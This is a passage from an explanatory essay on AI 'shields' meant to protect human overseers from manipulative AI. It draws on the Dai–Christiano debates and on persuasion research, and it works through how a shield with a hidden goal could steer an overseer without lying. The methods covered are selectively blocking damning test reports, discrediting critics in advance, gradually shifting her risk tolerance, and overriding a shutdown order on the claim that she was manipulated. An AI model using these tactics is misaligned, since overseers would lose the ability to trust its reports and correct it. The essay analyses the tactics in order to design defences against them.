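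The experiments can't refute total persuadability either. The 52% of opponents who weren't persuaded had each had one conversation with one AI. Total persuadability requires only that, for each of them, some message would have worked, and no experiment can try every message. A more capable AI might find messages that today's AI can't.

The useful measurement for overseers is how often a given kind of attacker gets people to make a given kind of bad decision. Experiments can measure this for today's AI, but for far more capable systems the argument has to rely on what is known about human reasoning in general.

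### Does human reasoning have adversarial examples?

An exchange in the comments on Wei Dai's 2018 post addressed whether people can be persuaded of anything. The post had compared human values to machine-learning systems that fail on specially constructed inputs, known as adversarial examples. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He argued that people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, so they should be able to notice when they are facing something like an adversarial example. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances, but thought it wasn't obvious that explicit reasoning would.

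Dai replied that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he said it is often wrong in the short or medium run, and perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach the right answer. He thought the persuasive but wrong arguments his post had warned about were probably adversarial examples for explicit reasoning.

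Dai granted that people have a safety mechanism, in which intuition and explicit reasoning check each other and people feel confused when the two disagree. This fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or if confidence in one overrides the other. Dai thought the mechanism often protects people from human manipulators, though he suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where it had failed. He doubted that it would protect them from an AI that searched much harder for a way around it.

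Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Dai told another commenter that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

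By the end, they disagreed about how closely the situations in which human judgment fails resemble ordinary experience. If the resemblance is close, an attacker could mislead the manager with a report that looks like any other. If it is not, the argument that would fool her is probably strange, which gives her a reason to stop and consult someone. Shah's point about human adaptability supports the second view, but it rests mostly on how people have dealt with nature and one another, and neither exposed them to a search for their weaknesses nearly as powerful as the one Dai had in mind.

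### What altered images do to people

Researchers have tested the original, visual kind of adversarial example on people. These are photographs whose pixels have been changed slightly so that a neural network mislabels them, for instance by confidently labeling an elephant as a clock. In 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* showed that such changes also raise people's error rates when they see the pictures only briefly. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down, so that it was just as noisy but no longer matched the picture.

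Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph did not show the thing they were asked about. Participants chose the version the network favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

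The effect is real but small, and it appeared because the question had no obviously right answer. Someone looking at the altered elephant still sees an elephant. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives further reason for caution. In its experiments, people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and their agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which images they showed and which answers they offered.

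These results don't settle the disagreement between Dai and Shah, since looking at a picture differs from following an argument. They fit Shah's view in that clear evidence mostly outweighed the manipulation. But the researchers designed the changes to fool networks and then tried them on people. An attacker that could test its messages on people, or on a good model of them, might do considerably better.

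### How wide is the range?

Overseers who were very hard to persuade of falsehoods would hardly need a shield, while overseers whom an AI could persuade of anything could not rely on their judgment to check one. People can both need a shield and be able to check it only if they fall between these extremes.

In a simple model, an AI trying to win over one person succeeds with probability *p*, whether it is an attacker with a bad proposal or a bad shield seeking approval. The attacker makes 20 separate attempts and needs only one success, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The bad shield has to convince all five examiners, who judge it independently, so it is approved with probability *p*⁵. If each examiner approves a good shield 90% of the time, all five approve it 59% of the time.

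| Chance of persuading one person (*p*) | Attacker succeeds at least once in 20 attempts | Bad shield convinces all five examiners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Almost never |
| 5% | 64% | Almost never |
| 20% | 99% | 0.03% |
| 50% | Almost always | 3% |
| 70% | Almost always | 17% |
| 90% | Almost always | 59% |

If *p* is 1%, the overseers already have nearly a one in five chance of making a disastrous decision, which is good reason to want a shield. If *p* is 70%, their check still works fairly well, because good shields pass more than three times as often as bad ones. At 90%, good and bad shields pass equally often, so approval doesn't help tell them apart. On these assumptions, there is a wide range of *p* in which overseers have reason to want a shield and can still check it usefully, because an attacker has to succeed only once, while a bad shield has to succeed five times.

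But real examiners are not independent. If whatever convinces one convinces them all, then with *p* at 70%, bad shields pass 70% of the time and good ones 90%, so the check is much weaker.

A bad shield may also be more persuasive than an attacker of equal ability. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) treats trust as likely to make people easier to influence, including trust that an AI has earned by performing well. Overseers work with a shield every day and expect it to be on their side, while an attacker may have to start without their trust.

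The same paper suggests that people are probably easier to persuade on vague questions, such as which research method to use, than on concrete ones, and that experts are probably harder to persuade than novices. If so, a company has some control over how easily its examiners can be persuaded. It can choose experts and ask them "Did the shield flag at least 20 of these 25 messages?" instead of "Is this a good shield?"

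Some protection doesn't require a capable shield. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation, but telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect, in an experiment on 60 British policy proposals chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a general warning that people read before the conversation. A fixed warning is a very weak shield, but anyone can read all of it, and it can't adapt its wording to persuade them.

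With today's AI, people seem to fall inside the range. Language models converted about half of their opponents on policy questions and won people over to false answers about 70% of the time. Those rates are high enough to make protection worthwhile, and low enough that several careful examiners should catch many bad shields. The final trials, in which false answers did nearly as well as true ones, suggest that some people may already be close to the top of that range.

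It is much harder to say when more capable AI might push them past it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. At that rate, raising the average shift in the same study from 12 points to 30 would take ten more tenfold increases, or ten billion times as much computing power. But Simon notes that additional training aimed at persuasion mattered even more than model size, so progress could be much faster than this.

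A company could respond by choosing and examining its shield while its people's judgment is still good enough. The shield would then have to cope with later attackers more capable than any its examiners had seen. If the shield needed an upgrade, the company would have to check the new version too, and by then its examiners might be easier to fool.

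## How can a shield steer an overseer without telling a lie?

A shield that blocks or summarises messages determines what evidence an overseer has, so it can change her decision without making a false or even a persuasive statement. This can work even if she is hard to persuade. Choosing expert overseers and asking them precise questions gives a company little protection, since an expert who reasons well can still be misled by a selective set of facts.

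### Blocking part of the bad news

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can influence a perfectly rational person just by controlling what she learns. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law makes him report the full results. If he chooses the investigation that maximizes convictions, she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows why he chose it.

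The same thing can happen with a shield. Suppose the manager reviews 100 AI systems and knows that 30 are safe. Every unsafe system produces one damning test report, and safe systems produce none. She approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a shield, she sees all 70 reports, so she rejects the unsafe systems and approves the 30 safe ones.

Now suppose a shield handles the reports, and its hidden goal is to get as many systems approved as possible. It blocks three sevenths of the reports, picked at random. The manager receives the other 40 and rejects those systems. She hears nothing about the remaining 60, of which 30 are safe and 30 are unsafe:

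P(safe | no report) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This just meets her standard, so she approves all 60. The shield has doubled the number of approvals, and half the systems she approved are unsafe. She knew the blocking rate and made no mistake in her reasoning.

The shield can't block any more than this. If it blocked half the reports, a system with no report would be only about 46% likely to be safe, and she would approve nothing. Her beliefs also have to average out at the true figure of 30%. They do, because she is certain that 40 systems are unsafe and thinks the other 60 are as likely to be safe as not. The shield can't change that average, but it can concentrate the bad news on 40 systems and leave the other 60 just likely enough to be safe for her to approve them.

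The manager gets 70 of her 100 decisions right, the same number she would get right by rejecting every system without reading anything. If wrongly approving a system is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the reports that reach her don't improve her decisions overall.

The result depends heavily on what she believes about the shield:

| Reports the shield blocks | Reports she thinks it blocks | Systems she approves | Share of those that are unsafe |
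|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | None |
| Three sevenths | Three sevenths | 60% | 50% |
| All | None | 100% | 70% |
| All | All | None | – |

If the overseer wrongly believes that the shield blocks nothing, she will take the absence of a report as proof that a system is safe. The shield can then get her to approve every system by blocking every report. If she knows that it blocks every report, she learns nothing from their absence. She still thinks each system is 30% likely to be safe, so she approves none.

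Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would win the prosecutor more convictions, as long as the judge is rational and understands the situation. So 60% is an upper limit for the shield too, and a perfectly rational overseer who understood her shield could not be persuaded of just anything. The shield can exceed the limit only if she reasons badly or misunderstands how it works.

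A stricter standard lowers the highest possible approval rate, which is 30% divided by the probability of safety she requires. If she requires 90%, the shield can get at most a third of the systems approved, and only one in ten of those will be unsafe. But a strict standard doesn't help if she wrongly thinks the shield blocks nothing, because she will then be certain that every system without a report is safe.

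This kind of steering works on a well-informed overseer only if the shield keeps to its blocking rate. A shield that decided case by case would have an incentive to block every report, and a manager who expected this would approve nothing. Human persuaders often need laws or a reputation to make such a commitment believable, but a company can fix the rate in a shield's software. A fixed design therefore makes a shield better suited to partial blocking, as well as easier to examine.

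A shield that only adds warnings can have the same effect by choosing which warnings to withhold. If the manager has stopped reading the reports and only checks for warnings, a shield that gives no warning about three sevenths of the unsafe systems will get the same 60 approved.

### When missing evidence counts as bad news

Economists who study disclosure reply that people who know what evidence ought to exist can treat its absence as a bad sign, in which case hiding it gains nothing.

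Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. He can't lie about the number but may be vague. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number his statement allows, he does best to state the exact number.

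In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of the facts he knows about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he reveals everything that matters to her decision.

This reasoning doesn't help the manager in the original example, where only unsafe systems produced reports, so a missing report was a good sign. Her company could change that by requiring a report on every system. If the shield can't forge a clean report and blocks a damning one, the manager can see that a report is missing. She rejects any system without a report and again approves only the 30 safe ones.

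Medicine has a similar safeguard. As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Readers of the register then know which results should be reported. A company could likewise list every planned test of an AI system and give the overseer the list through a channel the shield doesn't control.

The reply depends on several conditions that often fail for shields. One is that the receiver knows the evidence exists. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors can't tell whether a company's managers have no news or are hiding bad news, so the managers disclose only part of what they know. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, also find that complete truthfulness breaks down when the audience is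 unsure what the speaker knows.

Different invented figures show why. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are safe, every system is due a report, and half of all tests crash without producing one. If the shield blocks nothing, the manager receives no report on 40 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. Each of those 50 is 80% likely to be safe, which meets her 50% standard, so she approves them all. If the shield also hides the damning reports on the other 10 unsafe systems, she has no report on 60 systems, each still 67% likely to be safe. She approves those too, even if she knows exactly what the shield is doing, because she can't tell a hidden report from a crashed test. The number of unsafe systems she approves doubles from 10 to 20.

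Much of what an overseer needs to hear is even less predictable than a test report. For example, an engineer might notice something odd in the logs and email the manager. If the shield blocks that email, the manager won't notice it's missing, because she wasn't expecting it.

A shield also has a legitimate reason to withhold messages. Grossman's buyers can assume the worst when a seller stays silent, because a seller with good news would have shared it. But a good shield blocks manipulative messages and probably some honest ones by mistake, so a notice that it has blocked a message doesn't mean the message contained bad news about the system. If the manager always assumed it did, an attacker could damage a safe system's prospects by sending manipulative messages about it for the shield to block. Unless someone audits the blocked messages, she can't be sure what to conclude from a notice.

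A manager may also have too little time to read all the evidence. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a certain number of facts, the salesman will show her the most favourable ones. A one-page summary of a 60-page case gives a biased shield the same opportunity. If the summary lists three test scores of 92, 90 and 88, a wary manager can conclude that the remaining scores are no higher than 88, but she can't tell whether they are 87 or 15. She would learn more by picking three tests at random and asking for those scores.

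People are often less suspicious than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which a sender could disclose or withhold information and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't been shown, at least without repeated feedback. Overseers may get very little feedback, since their bad approvals can go unnoticed.

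### Discrediting critics in advance

A shield can let someone else's objection reach the overseer and still make sure it has no effect. Suppose the shield tells the manager, "Your colleague in testing will probably say that this evaluation was flawed. He wanted to run it himself and has complained ever since." Both sentences may be true. When he objects, she discounts the objection, and the shield has also made a correct prediction.

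The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption. The speaker warns listeners that others will disagree, so that the disagreement has lost its force by the time they hear it. This can work even on people who are reasoning properly. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluation was flawed, and that her colleague would object to 80% of flawed evaluations and 10% of sound ones. His objection should then raise her estimate to about 67%. If the shield convinces her that he would object to 80% of evaluations whether or not they were flawed, his objection should leave her estimate at 20%.

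A shield should also warn an overseer about other people. She needs to know if a caller will pretend to be the head of security, or if a consultant owns shares in the company whose AI he is praising. How easily she can check a warning may be the useful distinction. She can look up a phone number or a list of shareholders, but a remark about a colleague's resentment could affect how she hears everything he says, and is very hard to disprove.

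The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, which leaves out relevant voices, from an echo chamber, which teaches its members to distrust them. Hearing the missing voices may be enough to burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it can strengthen the members' distrust, because the outsiders say just what the members expected them to say.

A shield that blocks messages can put its overseer in a bubble, while one that only warns her about them can put her in an echo chamber. With warnings alone, she still sees every message, but she gains little from reading one if she has already learned to distrust its author. Phoning a colleague to check on the shield also helps little if she has learned to distrust that colleague.

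### Persuasive explanations of the shield's verdicts

Overseers may ask a shield to explain why it treated a message as manipulative. An explanation helps if people find it less convincing when the verdict is wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this with an AI's answers to exam questions instead of a shield's verdicts.

The 205 participants, recruited from an American university and an online marketplace for paid tasks, each saw 40 questions on subjects ranging from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in reasoning style, kind of evidence cited, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based their rating on.

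In about 65% of cases, they said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases they gave right answers an average score of 4.59 and wrong answers 4.53, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they gave right answers an average of 5.76 and wrong answers 4.47.

The near-tie is less alarming than it sounds. Someone who knows the subject well enough to spot a wrong answer will probably report relying on their own knowledge, and so won't be counted among those who went by the explanation. Across all the questions, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants could tell them apart, but only slightly.

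They did worst when the answers were hard to check. On easy questions they rated right answers 4.98 and wrong ones 3.69, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Wrong answers also scored higher in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business. In mathematics, history and law, right answers scored higher by about a point or more.

Explanations that sounded like an expert's were generally the most persuasive. The two most effective combinations both used citations or statistics and a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional language usually did worse than neutral wording. A filter that removes emotional appeals would therefore miss some of the most effective explanations.

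Fan and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted an answer, not what they would have done about it, and few overseers will resemble people answering exam questions online. The explanations of wrong answers also had to argue for something false, which a shield may not need to do. Whether a strongly worded email counts as manipulative is partly a matter of judgment, so a shield could defend a bad verdict by accurately quoting only the lines that support it.

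The results suggest that when the manager checks the shield against original messages, she should read the messages before the shield's explanations. She can then compare the shield's verdict with an opinion she has already formed, which may be what helped participants when they already knew the subject.

### Influence that nobody intended

So far the shield has had, or could have had, a hidden goal. But even a sincere shield has to decide what to show people, and its choices can change what they want.

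In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. He would do better to choose a representative sample, or to ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose relevant photos.

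In Armstrong's harder version of the valet's task, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low running costs, the number of lives saved or the suffering of animals. Each approach fits something the billionaire already cares about, but they would leave him with different values. The valet has no neutral option, because any lesson has to emphasise something.

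Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden techniques can't keep an AI from manipulating people. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation could do so without breaking any rule on the list. He thinks a strongly corrigible AI would therefore have to work out what people truly value, a problem that corrigibility was supposed to let designers postpone.

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, Paul Christiano argued that people could instead look at what an AI is trying to do, by asking it what it hopes to achieve in a conversation. If it says that it is trying to change their values, they can tell it to stop. If it hides this, further questions may expose an inconsistency unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies. A series of such tests might distinguish an honest AI from one engaged in large-scale deception. Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead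 someone with truthful answers. For example, the valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

Wei Dai raised a different problem, in which a completely honest AI offers to go through the arguments for and against one of its user's values. It gives some kinds of argument slightly too much weight, and its effort to make the arguments easy to follow also makes them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get an honest answer to each, and still reach the wrong conclusion, without Christiano's tests detecting anything wrong.

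Dai worried that such errors could grow. Christiano had suggested that corrigibility tends to correct itself, because a roughly corrigible AI helps its users find and fix its remaining faults. Dai asked whether the AI should be answerable to the user who first switched it on or the user whose values it has since influenced. If the AI is answerable to the later user, its idea of what it should do changes along with him. A small misunderstanding about how he wants his values to develop could lead to a large change, and he might see nothing to correct.

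Suppose, using invented figures, that the manager will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system causes a serious accident. Her shield tolerates slightly too much risk, and the reading it chooses for her raises the risk she will accept by 2% each month. She notices no sudden change, but after five years she accepts about 3.3 times the original risk. If the shield asks her each month whether its selection suits her, she says yes, because she is judging the selection by a standard the shield has helped to shift.

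Christiano agreed that an AI should answer to its current user and that it could influence that user's values. He wanted it to influence them in the way the user wants, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected on their own. They could still reach wrong moral conclusions, as they can without AI, but a corrigible AI would understand this danger and be careful about irreversible decisions. He also pointed out that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they would not have endorsed.

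Dai answered that he wanted an AI as good at moral reasoning as it is at science or persuasion, not one that never makes moral mistakes. He also expected AI to affect values more than earlier technologies did, because most human communication might eventually pass through it. He and Christiano largely agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems, but Christiano considered them less urgent than making AI corrigible.

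Christiano's comparison with ordinary reflection is more reassuring for private individuals than for overseers. A company can write down the 1 in 1,000 limit and compare its manager's decisions with that figure instead of with her decisions from last month. It doesn't need her idea of acceptable risk to develop freely. If the limit turns out to be wrong, people should change it, but they can do so openly and for stated reasons.

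### Shields that keep beliefs sealed off on request

People may also ask a shield to protect them from changing their minds. Suppose a religious leader asks an AI how greater contact with AI will affect the congregation. The AI answers honestly that many members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend their beliefs. At the leader's request, it then filters what members read, prepares lessons that answer doubts before they arise, and watches for signs that anyone is wavering. The AI has deceived nobody and has done only what the leader wanted.

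Such requests could become common. If AI makes outside messages more manipulative, people will have good reason to fear them. AI will also make isolation easier, because a community could have its own high-quality novels, films and tutors that never challenge its beliefs.

Many people care more about a belief at the centre of their lives than about any general principle for forming beliefs, though optimists expect that people would want their beliefs to follow the evidence if they thought carefully about it. If an AI told them that the central belief was false, they might switch to another AI. Companies could design their models to insist on presenting opposing views, but those companies would then be deciding how much outside influence everyone should have. A widely accepted account of good reasoning might help settle which influences a shield should let in, though people may well judge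 any such account by whether it threatens what they already believe.

An overseer could cut herself off for much more ordinary reasons. The manager might tire of long emails from critics who think her company is reckless, and tell her shield to hold back anything alarmist. A strongly corrigible shield might warn her that this would make her worse at noticing its faults, but if she insisted, it would probably obey. As she saw fewer objections, the milder ones might begin to seem alarmist too, and she might ask for a stricter filter. Private individuals arguably have a right to choose such a filter, but the manager's decisions affect other people, so her company has good reason not to let her choose it alone.

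## Can a defending AI recognise manipulation as well as an attacker can produce it?

A shield that warns about manipulative messages or blocks them must be able to identify them. It isn't obvious that any AI could do this against an attacker far more capable than today's. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano debated the question in 2021, in the comments on a short story Christiano had published online. In the story, AI runs factories, investment funds and armies in ways people can no longer follow, so they judge it only by its results. Dai asked why the people in the story hadn't already gone collectively insane, with countries, political factions and individuals all aiming AI-powered propaganda at one another.

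Christiano replied that the AI in the story would still be good enough to defend people, and that most of them would never come across a hostile message. Dai wondered how they could avoid such messages without cutting off everyone except trusted people and AIs.

### Reading a message before the overseer does

Several of the defences Christiano described don't involve recognising manipulation in advance. People could ignore strangers, since an attacker usually can't force anyone to read anything. They could also require senders to accept legal liability or put down a deposit, which a sender would lose if the reader later judged the message harmful. With a deposit of $1,000 and a one in 20 chance of discovery, each manipulative message would cost its sender $50 on average. That would deter someone sending thousands of fraudulent emails, but not a company that stood to make millions from a single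 approval.

Christiano also expected automated systems to read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. He could then respond appropriately or decide not to read the message. Such a system might tell the manager that an email is meant to frighten her into approving a product today, and that it contains no new evidence about safety. When Dai asked for an example of the system's output, Christiano answered that it would depend on the attack. The system might explain the error behind a false claim, or help the reader keep to a policy on threats they had already chosen.

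Christiano thought the problem resembled computer security. It might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, but it didn't seem especially hard in principle. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, gives two reasons why minds may be harder to defend than computers. Cyberattacks eventually become visible, while people often never realise that someone has manipulated them. Software, unlike human attention, also has owners who will pay to protect it. The second reason matters less for overseers, because their employers have good reason to pay. But overseers can be as slow as anyone to realise that they have been fooled, and deposits and liability can only penalise manipulation that somebody discovers.

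### The parity argument

Christiano was optimistic mainly because he thought recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. In the simplest kind of attack, an AI writes many messages, predicts how the target would respond to each, and sends the one it expects to work best. A defender with the same abilities can make the same prediction about that message. If the attacker can predict that an email will raise the chance of the manager's approval from 20% to 70%, her shield can predict that too.

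Christiano added that a defender has to guard against every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. He thought the defender's other advantages, such as the deposits, would make up for some of this. A shield that has worked with the manager for months may also have more information about her than a stranger's AI does. In some experiments, weaker models have protected people from stronger ones, so a shield may not always have to be as strong as its attacker.

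Parity could be especially hard to reach for the overseers who need it most. If the manager is assessing the most capable AI her company has ever built, the only AI that can match it may be another copy of the same system. The copy would have the necessary skill but might also share the original's goals.

Even a shield as capable as the attacker needs to do more than predict a message's effect. A sound new test result could also raise the chance of approval from 20% to 70%, and the shield should let that through. The shield has to work out whether a message persuades the manager for a reason she would accept if she thought about it carefully. Dai asked how an AI could calculate that.

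### How an AI could correct for a manipulated judgment

Christiano answered with a simple model, which has three quantities:

- **X** is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, with plenty of time and good advice.
- **X′** is the judgment the person actually reaches.
- **X″** is the AI's best estimate of X, which it forms after seeing X′ and then acts on.

An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping this will also distort X″. Christiano argued that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way the message will push X″.

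For example, X could be the probability that the manager would ideally assign to a system being safe. The AI knows that an alarming story about a competitor raises her estimate by 20 points, whether or not the system is safe. After reading the story, she gives an estimate of 80%. The AI subtracts the 20 points and uses 60%, so the attacker gains nothing from the story.

The general result follows from a rule about good estimates, which is that nobody can predict which way their own estimate will move. If the AI expected new information to raise its estimate, it would raise the estimate now. An attacker that knows nothing the AI doesn't know can't predict the movement either:

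E[X″ | what the attacker knows] = E[X | what the attacker knows]

In words, the attacker's forecast of the AI's estimate is the same as the attacker's own honest estimate of X, whichever message it sends.

The message can still do damage by making X′ less informative. If a story is so powerful that everyone who reads it says 90%, the AI learns nothing about the system from the manager's answer and has to rely on what it believed before asking her. Christiano noted that the AI would know this had happened.

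Even so, an attacker could benefit from destroying information. Suppose the AI initially estimates a 60% chance that a system is safe, and the company approves any system above 50%. The manager's honest judgment would raise the estimate to 90% in six cases out of ten and lower it to 15% in the other four. The average is still 60%, but the company would reject the system in those four cases. If the attacker makes her judgment useless, the estimate stays at 60% and the company always approves. The attack raises the approval rate from 60% to 100% without changing the average estimate. The shield could prevent this by asking for her judgment before she reads the message, or by keeping the message from her.

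The result also depends on the shield knowing what the attacker knows. A research system that has found a serious fault in itself may know that the shield hasn't noticed it. The shield can allow for hidden faults in general, but it will be too optimistic about this particular system, and the system can predict that.

Using the model for oversight raises a further difficulty, because it protects the AI's estimate of what the manager should think but leaves her own mind as distorted as before. If she makes the decision herself, it depends on X′. If the AI acts on X″ instead, it is overruling her because it believes that someone has manipulated her. A bad shield could give the same reason for ignoring an order to shut down. Christiano acknowledged that an AI's deference to a person is quite different from treating that person's judgment as evidence, and that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation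 on which X depends.

### An attacker that picks from ordinary messages

Dai imagined a subtler attack than an alarming story. He would tell his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began spreading it to his friends. The AI would also try to avoid detection by Christiano's defences. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation about ethics, so Dai asked how a shield could tell the attack from the real Dai wanting to talk about ethics.

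Christiano suggested a simple version of such an attacker, which generates a few things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever does most to convince the reader of the chosen conclusion. Any one of these messages could have come from an honest person. But an honest person's messages would sometimes push the other way, while the attacker's keep pushing towards the same conclusion, so the errors add up. Christiano argued that a shield would notice this pattern after a few messages.

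Some invented figures illustrate how quickly that could happen. Suppose the pushes from ordinary messages follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the attacker always sends the most effective of 8. Its messages then push about 1.4 standard deviations on average. One push of that size proves little, since about one ordinary message in 13 is at least as strong. After 5 messages, the total push is about 7.1. The total for 5 ordinary messages has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, so the attacker's total is about 3.2 of these standard deviations above chance:

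(5 × 1.42) / √5 ≈ 3.2

Only about one honest writer in 1,400 would reach such a total by chance, so the total would be good grounds for suspicion if the shield can measure each push.

The attacker could respond by choosing from fewer messages. The table shows the results for different numbers of messages when the shield acts once the total is at least 3 standard deviations above chance.

| Messages the attacker chooses from | Average push per message | Messages sent before the shield acts | Total push by then |
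|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29 | 16 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2 | 5 |

If small pushes add up without fading, the gentlest attacker takes longest to catch and does the most damage in the meantime. That assumption may overstate what the attacker can do, since opinions barely moved when Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks. The risk of gradual manipulation still suggests that a shield should track a correspondent's influence over months instead of judging each message separately.

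The calculation also assumes that the shield knows what an ordinary conversation would look like. The attacker has seen all 8 candidates and knows that it picked the most effective one, while the shield sees only the message that arrives. If a colleague sends the manager five messages in favour of approval, he may be choosing his words to manipulate her, or he may have run five tests that the system passed. The total push could be identical in both cases.

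Christiano conceded this. He thought a shield with the attacker's abilities would be stuck only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the reader and the shield don't, or when there is some other reason to defer to those people. Overseers are often in this position, because they consult colleagues to learn things they don't know. A shield could ask the colleague for his test records, which would help with factual claims but much less with moral arguments, which have no such records.

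### Why attack may be easier to learn than defence

Dai pointed out in 2018 that an attacker can easily check whether it has succeeded. This matters even more because AI systems learn well from a clear score. An attacker could try thousands of approaches and keep what works, but a defender has no equally clear score to learn from.

A company might train a shield on messages that people have labelled as honest or manipulative. But the labellers would make their worst mistakes on the most skilful manipulation, because it looks honest to them, and the shield would learn to accept such messages. More labels wouldn't help if they came from people with the same weaknesses.

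An attacker only needs to predict a message's effect, but a shield also needs a standard for deciding which effects are bad. The parity argument shows only that an equally capable shield could make the prediction. Needing a standard makes the shield's task slightly harder when the manipulation relies on a false statement about a log file, since the shield can check the file, and much harder when the dispute is about values.

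Dai thought the owner's values could make the contest even more uneven. An AI has clear goals to spread and protect if its owner's goals are simple, or if the owner believes they are. If the owner has complicated values and real moral doubts, the AI must protect those values while leaving them free to change, so it can't treat every change as an attack.

### Arguments that neither side can grade

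Dai's hardest case was a false but very persuasive philosophical argument whose mistake neither the reader nor the reader's AI can find. He thought that detecting such arguments reliably would require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and which kinds lead to true conclusions. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of short posts, he argues that solving it could take at least several decades, judging by progress in comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. He considers it one of several problems that people may be unable to solve in time without a long pause in AI development.

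A shield could still detect that an argument is unusually persuasive for its kind, or that its author has sent arguments for only one side, and tell the reader without determining whether the conclusion is true. But people often argue for one side because they believe it, and some true conclusions have very persuasive arguments behind them.

Dai tried to imagine a filter that didn't judge arguments. Christiano's AI could model what Dai might naturally say and flag anything improbable as a sign that someone had compromised him. The model would also have to predict how Dai might change his mind. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would raise his risk of being blocked, and he might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend on which new ideas the filters could predict, and Dai feared that early mistakes in the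 filters could become permanent.

An overseer could lose valuable information in the same way. Suppose an attacker compromises 1% of the manager's colleagues each year, and each suddenly turns against a project he used to support. Another 2% of the honest colleagues do the same because they have found a real fault. A filter that blocked everyone who changed sides would silence about two honest people for every compromised one, including the honest people the manager most needed to hear from.

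Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, which was to look at what a message would do to the reader instead of guessing whether its author was malicious or compromised. A shield that worked this way could let through a surprising message from a colleague as long as the message contained good evidence. But he agreed that when the attack consists of plausible remarks about ethics, as in Dai's example, his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter.

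### Postponing moral questions

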